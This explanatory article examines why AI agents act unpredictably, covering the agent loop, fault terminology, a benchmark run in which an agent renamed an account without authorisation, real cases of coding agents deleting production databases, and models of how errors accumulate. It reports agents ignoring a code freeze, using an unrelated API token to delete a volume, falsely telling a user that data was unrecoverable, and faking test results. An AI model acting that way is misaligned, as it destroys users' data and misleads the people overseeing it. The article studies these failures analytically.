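# Unpredictable behaviour of AI agents and the difficulty of tracing an action to a faulty model output

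## How a model's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line, a company's chat system or a payments service. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and carries out what it writes. People use agents to repair code, answer customers, fill in forms and search the web. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that misreads an instruction can delete a database or refund the wrong customer, and then continue working from the result.

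Such mistakes are hard to foresee and trace. An agent may act differently from one attempt at a task to the next, because the software usually picks the model's words partly at random. By the time someone notices the damage, the output that caused it may be dozens of steps back, in a record where each line looks sensible on its own. These problems can arise from ordinary error, without an attacker or an agent that works against its users.

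### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. One of the eleven, the research system Mini-SWE-Agent, has only about 100 lines of Python. It consists of a loop, one input template, one tool (a command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and the number of steps. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair tasks, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Commercial harnesses add permissions, memory and recovery to the same basic loop.

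Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear old log files off a server. The request goes first to the harness, which assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and, from the second step on, the history of the work so far. This text contains all the information the model has about this particular server.

The model then produces an output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely every possible token is, and the system selects one. According to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, systems often sample from the likely tokens because always choosing the most likely one tends to produce repetitive text. The output might contain a sentence of reasoning followed by a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format. Here, the tool call specifies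 the command line as the tool and includes a command that deletes everything in a certain folder.

Nothing has happened on the server yet. The harness now finds the tool call in the model's output, checks its form and turns it into something a program can run. OpenHands, a widely used open-source harness, converts each call into a typed action with fixed fields, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Checking the form stops a malformed call but lets through a well-formed call to delete the wrong folder, because that call has the same form as the correct one.

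The tool then runs and deletes the files. The harness adds whatever the tool returns to the history. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle for the version of OpenHands tested in the paper. At each step, the model receives the history and the latest observation and writes the next action, which the harness executes as a shell command, Python code or a browser operation. The result becomes the next observation. For a browser, this is usually a snapshot and a text outline of the page. A step is one turn of output, action and result, and a run is all the steps in one attempt at a task.

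A successful delete command normally prints nothing, even if it deleted the wrong folder. In the example, this empty output is added to the history, and the model generates its next output from a history in which the job appears to have gone well. According to *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), an OpenHands run ends when the agent issues a "finish" action, reaches a limit such as the maximum number of iterations, or meets an error. The finish action is also a model output, so it can be wrong too.

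When conventional software deletes the wrong files, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible, read the condition that triggered it, and reproduce the deletion by running the code on the same data. An agent's programmer writes only the loop, and the model generates the delete command during the run from an input that the harness assembled for that one step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two further differences between agents and conventional systems. A conventional system attaches a key to a request so that the server can recognise a duplicate, which makes the request safe to repeat. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so the second version may not match the first. Conventional integrity checks also confirm only that a stored item is intact, so they can miss false information in an agent's memory.

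### Fault, error and failure

Wang and colleagues take their vocabulary from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people must be able to trust. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure occurs when the system does not do what it was meant to do. If the model misreads a folder's name and files go missing as a result, the misreading is the fault and the missing files are the error. If the agent notices in time and restores the files from a backup, it may still avoid a failure.

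Whether a run has failed depends on what it was meant to do, which Wang and colleagues write as a specification *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is the required outcome, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, *A* is the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* is its budget. A run completes its task if *G* holds in the final state. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every action it took belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* held throughout. An agent can therefore deliver what the user asked for and still fail, for example by disclosing a confidential file along the way. It can also miss *G* without doing harm if the specification allows it to stop and hand the matter to a person.

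Faults can enter at every stage of the loop. The instruction may already contain an error that the agent could not have known about, such as the name of a server that the company has since retired. The model may also misread a sound instruction or a later result. Xu and colleagues report a run in which an agent asked a coworker whom it should introduce itself to next. The coworker recommended talking to a woman on another team, but the agent treated the task as complete without contacting her.

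A model can plan badly even when it has read its input correctly. Wang and colleagues class a wrong choice made on adequate information as a decision fault. They class fabrication separately, where an output asserts something that no step had observed. Some of the fabrications they describe were tool arguments, such as dummy text that the model supplied in place of a real access key for a map service. The tool was also at fault because it reported success, when an error message would have exposed the dummy text.

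Some faults lie outside the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a welcome pop-up on a file-sharing site blocked the OpenHands agent, which worked from a text version of the page and could not close the pop-up. A second agent that browsed visually had less trouble with it. The harness can also produce an answer that no agent wrote. In some runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent, and the surrounding script then printed a final answer itself. Other faults occur when one agent passes a task to another. Wang and colleagues found teams in which a manager agent had passed on a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents doing the work never received the real question.

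A better model would help with the misread reply but would do little about the script that prints its own answers. An engineer who sees only the bad result cannot tell which kind of problem caused it.

### The renamed account

A run from the benchmark TheAgentCompany shows how a single fault can take up all the steps that follow it. For the benchmark, Xu and colleagues built an imaginary software firm with 175 tasks, internal websites and a chat system. The agent's colleagues on the chat are also language models, each with a written profile. One of them, Alex Turner, is a software engineer on the team for a low-code platform. Xu and colleagues released the logs of their experiments, and Wang and colleagues later examined the log of this run.

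The task was to ask Alex Turner over chat for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The log covers 22 minutes and holds 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. The agent was using the chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then wrote a message addressed to Alex, asking for the repository's location, but sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, it had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

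Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure at the step where the agent chose to rename an account, although it could have searched the user directory. The task did not authorise changes to anyone's account. The agent's second wrong action was to message the wrong colleague, which produced the false belief that Alex Turner has the question. The rest of the run depends on that belief. "Belief" here means a statement in the run's history that the model treats as true in later outputs, and the term does not assume any view about the minds of language models.

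All 81 waiting turns relied on that statement. Waiting is the right thing to do if Alex has the question, so a reviewer who opened the log at turn 50 would find nothing odd there. The loop also fed the belief back to the model, because each report of waiting was added to the history used to produce the next output. Two earlier results had shown evidence that something was wrong, according to Wang and colleagues, but the agent did not act on it in any later step.

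In their terms, the fault is the choice to rename. It left two errors, one in the chat system's record of who is who and one in the agent's own history. The run also failed in two ways, by missing the required outcome and by taking an action outside its permitted set. Repairing one error doesn't repair the other. An engineer could restore the agent's memory to the moment before the choice and let it try again, but the account on the chat system would still carry Alex Turner's name.

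The link between the renaming and the misdirected message is weaker than the others in this chain because it is an inference. The waiting clearly depended on the message, since the agent kept reporting that it expected a reply. But the agent might have written to the wrong colleague even without the renaming, and in that case undoing the rename would have protected the user directory but not saved the task. Wang and colleagues' scheme marks dependencies as observed, supported by an intervention or hypothetical. To settle whether the renaming misdirected the message, somebody would have to change that step and run the agent again.

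### Two questions about one action

A complete log is enough to identify the output that led to the account's new name. An investigator can work backwards from the changed record to the tool call that changed it, then to the output that contained the call, and finally to the input the model had received.

A complete log has to include the input the model received at each step and anything the harness did by itself. OpenHands keeps an event log of commands, edits and results, which *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes as also serving as the agent's memory. However, the model's input at a given step can differ from this log. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* notes that the OpenHands harness inserts extra instructions into a user's message when certain keywords occur, and that it can condense the history. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that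 OpenAI's coding agent Codex also manages what stays in the input because of the limits of language models. A log that leaves out the assembled input may lack the sentence that set off the action. If the log leaves out what the harness did by itself, an investigator of the Magentic-One runs would try to trace an answer to an agent when no agent wrote it.

People can use such a log to settle disagreements about what happened. Xu and colleagues, in a two-sentence account of what appears to be the same episode, say the agent could not find the right person on the chat and renamed "another user". Wang and colleagues, who describe the episode in more detail, say instead that the agent renamed the account it was using. Anyone can check this against the released log.

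The log does not show why the model produced that output. Xu and colleagues classify the episode as "Deceiving oneself" and write that agents in this position sometimes "try to be clever" and skip the hard part of a task. That is an interpretation, and the log is also consistent with a model that had confused the form for editing a user with the form for finding one.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this reasoning is self-reported and can differ from what actually drove the behaviour. It recommends checking each stated intention against the action and the tool result that followed. The paper also tests attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by their influence on a prediction. On an ordinary classification task, these methods gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of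 0.86. When applied to agents, they identified general traits associated with success across many runs, but did not reliably show which requirement a particular failed run had broken. A language model that checked the logs against a written list of requirements did this better, though its verdicts show where in the run the breakdown occurred and not what in the model caused it.

Part of the cause may lie outside the run. CSET lists training data, training goals, the model's architecture, the surrounding software and the conversation so far as interacting influences, and concludes that "Why did the AI do that?" has no single answer. In one of its examples, from April 2026, two training processes together caused OpenAI's GPT models to mention goblins excessively. A log of any one conversation would have shown the mentions of goblins but not the training that caused them.

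The answer to the first question is enough to restore Alex Turner's name. A company that wants to know whether its agent would rename an account again needs an answer to the second question, or must run the agent many times and count how often it does so.

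## Reported incidents and what they establish

The agent that took Alex Turner's name worked for a fictional firm, and researchers published its log. When an agent damages a real company's data, the public usually sees only posts by the person who lost the data, a statement from a supplier, and news articles based on both. Three cases between July 2025 and July 2026 are documented well enough first-hand to follow events from the request to the repair. In each, a coding agent deleted a live database.

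### The code freeze at SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for software company founders, was building an app for that community on Replit. Replit's users describe a program in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs the code. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the project, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July.

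Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze" meant to protect live systems, and SaaStr reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from database queries, "panicked", and ran destructive commands on the live data. This order of events may well be right, but "panicked" is a guess at why the agent ran the commands.

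At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customers. The agent had direct access to it while it worked, so it did not need to find a password. SaaStr accepts some blame because it had never considered that testing and live customers might share a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could undo the deletion. That was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If so, the model had to answer about recovery without the correct answer in its input.

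Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, calling it "Unacceptable and should never be possible". According to CPO Magazine, he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, and according to its current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought they still did not enforce a code freeze. Masad's statement supports the outline of the story, but the details, including the empty queries, come from the customer.

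### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the company's founder was using the built-in agent in Cursor, a code editor, for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

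The founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request, which deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

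Accounts disagree about which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key, for Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Railway both contradict this and say it was a Railway token. According to Crane, the token was created so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains from the command line. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's description for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is consistent with Crane's and adds that the token was a long-lived API token on the user's own machine, with access to everything in the account.

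Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and project tokens limited to one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong about environments but has a stronger case on operations, since none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to a task such as managing domains. Only a separate login system for third-party apps has permissions that specific.

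Crane also believed that deleting the volume had deleted the backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In a post of 27 April, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway also keeps separate disaster copies offsite. Crane could not have known this when publishing the long post, about 30 hours after the deletion. The post shows that a first-hand account can be wrong about parts of a system that its author cannot see.

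The two companies agree on the command, the token and the volume. The explanation for the deletion comes from a statement the agent wrote at Crane's request, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Such statements are poor evidence of what caused an action.

### A live database in a disposable slot

On 28 July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the database of a personal web project within ten minutes. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. While reworking some comparison pages on the site, the developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to read the code repository, run commands, and repair problems in the database's content and table structure.

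The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through stored scripts called migrations. To work out what the structure should look like, older versions of Prisma wipe a spare "shadow" database and replay all the migrations in it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two structures, and supplied the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma wiped the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.

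All 22 tables were reset. The reset deleted nearly 130 records describing tools, along with users, reviews and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Two tables no longer existed afterwards because the old migrations had never included them. Within minutes the agent went from posting routine progress reports to saying that it had to stop and check for damage, and then admitted that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

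In this case the developer had knowingly given the agent access, so it did not have to search for a key. The account comes from a single witness, but its technical part is easy to check. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), written for the company that makes Prisma, Will Madden confirms that the tool wipes a shadow database without asking at the start of every run. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to enter an address by hand. Prisma's manual already included a warning against entering the live database's address there.

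A second case from 2026 is similar, but the evidence is weaker. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment for stock-options software. Some of the folders it was clearing were junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. The project's stored history was damaged beyond recovery. The source is a Reddit post, which the developer had deleted by the time TechRadar published *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*.

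One widely read story from October 2026 may have involved no AI agent. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had let an agent into a server, where it deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* carried the story abroad, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had treated the claim as open to question a day earlier. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). The raw footage survived, and editors are cutting the series again for 2027. TV4 has its own interest in the outcome, but its investigation is stronger evidence than a claim from unnamed sources. A collection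 of incidents based on the first headlines would therefore include an agent failure that probably did not happen.

### Model error or unchecked power

People who have studied these deletions give two explanations. One is that the model made a mistake a competent engineer would not have made. The other is that somebody let a component that was bound to make mistakes send commands to a system that would carry out any of them.

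Abdelwahab writes that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on its own reading of the task, which "can drift". The PocketOS agent, for example, judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Lemkin drew a similar lesson from the Replit case, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which quotes a warning that nobody can trust such agents "by design". Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It says OpenAI fixed a bug involving a user's home folder but did not address the model's broader readiness to act without permission, which OpenAI's own safety document had noted.

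Madden takes the second view: "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Database tools have long relied on users to know what they are doing, Madden argues, and agents "just stumble into the pitfalls faster". When a warning stops an automated run, the error message may name the flag that overrides it, and an agent trying to complete the command will often add the flag. Despite the anger at Cursor's agent, Crane wanted readers to understand the event as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Crane argues that a rule in a model's instructions is only advice, so the systems that receive the model's commands have to enforce it.

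All of these sources have something at stake. Railway sells hosting, Prisma was announcing a version without a reset command or a shadow database, and Crane was a harmed customer who had already contacted lawyers. Their admissions against their own interest therefore deserve more weight. Railway concedes that its API carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them, and SaaStr concedes that it misunderstood its own set-up.

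The Replit case strongly supports both explanations. The agent acted against a clear, repeated instruction to freeze changes, so its output was wrong. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. If Replit had separated test and live data, as it later did, the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

The best evidence of model error at PocketOS is that the agent searched unrelated files for a key. Its staging task gave it no reason to use a credential meant for something else. Its instructions were less clear than some accounts suggest. In its statement, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool that stores a project's code history. That rule covers deleting a disk volume only by extension, though the agent also quoted a blunter instruction never to guess. The token's unlimited reach and an API that acted at once point to causes outside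 the model. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user replying to sungkhum blamed PocketOS for leaving a live key in a random file.

Crane complained that Railway never asked for confirmation. A Hacker News thread mirrored by Brian Lovin includes the objection that programs call an API, so there is nowhere for a person to type "DELETE". Railway's remedy needs no confirmation step. Its API now accepts a deletion request but waits 48 hours before erasing anything.

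The Prisma case gives the most support to the view that the tool was at fault. The developer had authorised repairs to the schema, and the agent chose a harmless-sounding command for comparing structures. Its mistake was to use one wrong address, which people do often enough that the manual warns about it. The agent also stopped and reported the damage, contrary to Abdelwahab's generalisation that agents that err tend to keep going. However, a careful engineer would have read the manual's warning before pointing the tool at the only live copy. The developer also gave a reason to suspect the model, saying that earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, had worked on the same project and "never wiped my database", though it is unclear whether they had the same access.

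Wisp, a software company that lost its own data, investigated the cause more carefully than most. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how Wisp's staff first read every automated database workflow to rule out a cause other than the agent. The automated pipeline for the live database could run only two safe commands. The agent had picked up the live database's address, without looking for it, from a settings file in its working folder. Wisp concludes that without that file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

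Removing the permission would have prevented the harm, but the file would also have done no harm if the agent had written a different command. In Wang and colleagues' terminology, the command was the fault and the permission allowed it to become a failure. Railway's API had accepted deletions from scripts on the same terms for years, but a programmer had written each script's request in advance. The permission became dangerous when a different kind of caller, the PocketOS agent, began to use it and composed its own request during the run.

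The two camps therefore agree on most of the facts and differ on what to repair first. The case for starting with permissions is that engineers can check them by sending a delete command to a read-only copy and watching it fail. No comparable check shows that a model will never write such a command. Permissions also have limits, and Madden admits that no tool can stop a program that already holds the keys from opening its own connection. Some mistakes need only the authority that the task itself requires, and an agent that can trade needs some power over the money. The security company Cyera describes a case in which a user told an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, into another of the user's trading accounts.

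### What the collections add

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by researchers at Cyera, draws on 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. The researchers cleaned and grouped them with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results manually. They judged 344 incidents to be verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous system caused harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

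The largest group of serious cases is 65 incidents of deleted data and destroyed code. According to Halamish and Tokarev, in almost all of them a coding agent with access to a command line or a code repository ran destructive commands without a confirmation step. In other cases, agents did less visible damage by inventing records that staff took for real data, or by faking test results that hid broken code. The collection shows that the three deletions were not isolated, and that agents also cause other kinds of harm.

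The numbers in Cyera's article need caution. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, but the stated total is 188, and the article does not explain whether some incidents are counted twice. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. Some entries are only loosely related to agents' actions. In the Sears case, the exposed customer records were in a publicly accessible database, a fault that could occur without an agent. Cyera sells data-security products, and its list of remedies includes controls of the kind it sells. It acknowledges that its sources favour dramatic public events and probably miss those that leave no trace.

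They also found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. The rise could also be explained by more people using agents, even if each agent were as safe as before, or by more journalists looking for such stories after the first few became famous.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors maintain, is better for looking up a case than for counting cases. Its *Incident 1676* covers the Prisma deletion and marks the companies' involvement as alleged. The entry's three reports are the developer's Reddit post and two web articles about the same event. One article places the deletion in early August, although Antipov and Madden had both written about it by 30 July. The database also groups later incidents with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" under the first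 one reported, so a thousand similar deletions could in principle appear as one incident.

Security lists also have a gap, because they weren't designed to show how often agents make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, includes the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents". But according to Cyera, all seven failure modes that Microsoft added to its own list in 2026 assume an attacker.

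### Frequency and the second run

Sixty-five deletions of live data would be alarming in ten thousand runs but a very good record in a billion, so estimating how often agents delete live data requires the number of runs in which they could have done so. None of the collections includes that number.

Claw Times reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security, in which 65% of organisations had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous 12 months. This suggests that the public cases are a small part of the total. The figure cannot be turned into a risk per run, because an organisation that ran one agent once counts the same as one that ran thousands every day, and the incidents include leaks and delays as well as deletions.

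Selective reporting also distorts what the cases seem to show about causes. If an agent issues the same delete command but its token doesn't allow deletion, it gets an error message and nobody posts about it. Every deletion in a collection of incidents therefore involves an agent that was able to delete, however common or rare that ability is among agents in general.

The missing confirmation step raises the same problem. Suppose 95 of every 100 deletions happened in runs without one. If 95 of every 100 ordinary runs also lack it, the figures are no evidence that confirmation helps. If only half of ordinary runs lack it, deletions are 19 times as frequent in runs without confirmation as in runs with it. Halamish and Tokarev report the share of deletions that happened without confirmation but not the share of ordinary runs that lack it, so their advice to require approval for deletions rests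 on how the mechanism works rather than on their count.

A report of one run also cannot show what the agent would have done on another attempt. The harness usually samples the model's output, so if the PocketOS agent had met the same mismatch again, it might have asked Crane what to do. It might have deleted the volume in nine attempts out of ten, or in one out of a thousand. Crane's post is equally consistent with either rate, since nobody would have written it after a harmless attempt. The rate matters to anyone deciding whether to keep using the model, because a few tests would expose the more frequent failure but hundreds could miss the rarer one.

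Measuring how often the agent would issue the delete command again would require restoring the files, the token, the test environment and the exact input the model had received, replacing the delete command with a harmless substitute, and running the agent from that point many times. The public accounts include the final command and the agent's apology but not the full input. The lack of repeated runs also weakens the Prisma developer's comparison of Opus 5 with earlier models, which sets one session of about ten minutes against an unknown number of sessions with the others.

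## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of error over a long run. Mathematical models use the error rate per step to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. They differ mainly in what they assume about the steps that follow an error.

### Independent steps

In the simplest model, a task has *N* necessary steps, the agent gets each one right with the same probability *p*, and a mistake at one step does not affect the others. Independent probabilities multiply, so the agent gets every step right with probability *p*ᴺ. With *p* = 0.99, the chance of a flawless run is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500 steps. It falls below one half at 69 steps.

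In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this kind of reasoning to models that write one token at a time, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions but draws a more hopeful conclusion. If an agent's step accuracy is *p*, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore lengthens the task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. In the paper's tests GPT-5, reasoning before it answered, looked up and added 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the steps were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

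The pessimistic conclusion also requires that no error is ever repaired. A coding agent can write a faulty line, run the tests, fix the line and still complete its task. For such an agent, *p*ᴺ is only the chance of a flawless run, and the chance of success can be much higher. The formula still applies to irreversible errors. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data that has no backup, and these errors are independent, the agent has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without such a loss.

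The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is also strong. Suppose agents average 99% accuracy per step over 100 steps. If errors are independent, 37% of runs will be flawless. But the same average is possible with no flawless runs, if every run contains exactly one mistake, or with 99% flawless runs, if one run in a hundred gets every step wrong and the rest make no mistakes. An engineer can therefore test the assumption by comparing the actual share of flawless runs with the share expected from the average accuracy per step.

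### The half-life of success

Agents' tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related technical fields.

Suppose an agent fails with probability *λ*Δ in each short stretch of a task, where a stretch is the work a human does in Δ minutes. A task of *t* minutes has *t*/Δ stretches, and the agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − *λ*Δ) to the power *t*/Δ. As the stretches get shorter, this probability approaches exp(−*λt*), the formula for radioactive decay. The rate *λ* is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute of work given success so far. The success rate falls to one half at *t* = ln(2)/*λ*, which Ord calls the agent's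 half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

This model has one free parameter, so its predictions are easy to check. An agent's 80% horizon, the longest task it completes 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For 99% reliability the fraction is about 1/70, and for 99.9% about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times.

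*agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the half-life model to question the case for more than $2 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure. That same month, Ord withdrew the model's assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which success falls as exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically near 0.6, and humans had a *k* of about 0.37.

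The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, but a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives 31 seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

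The hazard may appear to fall only because tasks differ in difficulty, even if it is constant within each task. Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 60 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 70% of ten-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 11% on one-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 26%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot rule it out. The same curves are even compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

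Zhao tests whether the hazard is constant by using several runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a task both succeed with probability exp(−2*λt*), the same as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so the test still works on a mix of them, provided that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no confidence interval in the main analyses indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising hazard.

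The test also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, where the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Longer lists of numbers in the input accounted for most of the difference. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to about that of the short task. The tasks used no tools, and Zhao tested only one other model, which showed a larger drop. Still, the result shows that an error rate measured on short tasks may not apply to long ones, even for identical steps.

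### Errors that an agent can repair

Wang and colleagues add recovery with a model that has three states. A run starts clean. At each step it becomes contaminated with probability *q*, which means that it now contains an error. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. If *c* and *x* are the chances that the run is clean or contaminated, the next step changes them as follows:

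- new *c* = (1 − *q*)*c* + *rx*
- new *x* = *qc* + (1 − *r* − *b*)*x*

Survival, the chance that the run has not yet failed, is *c* + *x*. The table comes from applying these two lines 100 times, starting from a clean run, with *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a particular agent.

| Recovery rate *r* | Chance that an error leads to failure before recovery | Survival after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
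|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 77% | 73% |

The second column, *b*/(*r* + *b*), is the share of errors that lead to failure before the agent repairs them, and it explains the rest of the table. With *r* = 0.5, an agent that is free of errors is as likely to make one as before, but only one error in eleven leads to failure. To reach 77% survival without recovery, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. But the advantage of improving recovery over reducing errors shrinks as recovery improves. Starting from *r* = 0.5, halving the error rate raises survival to 88%, slightly more than the 87% from raising *r* to 0.95, the highest value the model allows.

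Survival still declines exponentially when an agent can recover from errors, because the failure rate in this model settles at a constant value after the first few dozen steps. The half-life is then about 79 steps with *r* = 0.1 and 266 with *r* = 0.5. An agent that repairs most of its errors can do much longer tasks, but its chance of success still shrinks towards zero as the tasks get longer.

Real agents may recover less often than the table's middle row assumes. With an *r* of 0.1, the agent eventually repairs two errors in three, but Li and Cai (2026) found in *ReflectPO* that Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks.

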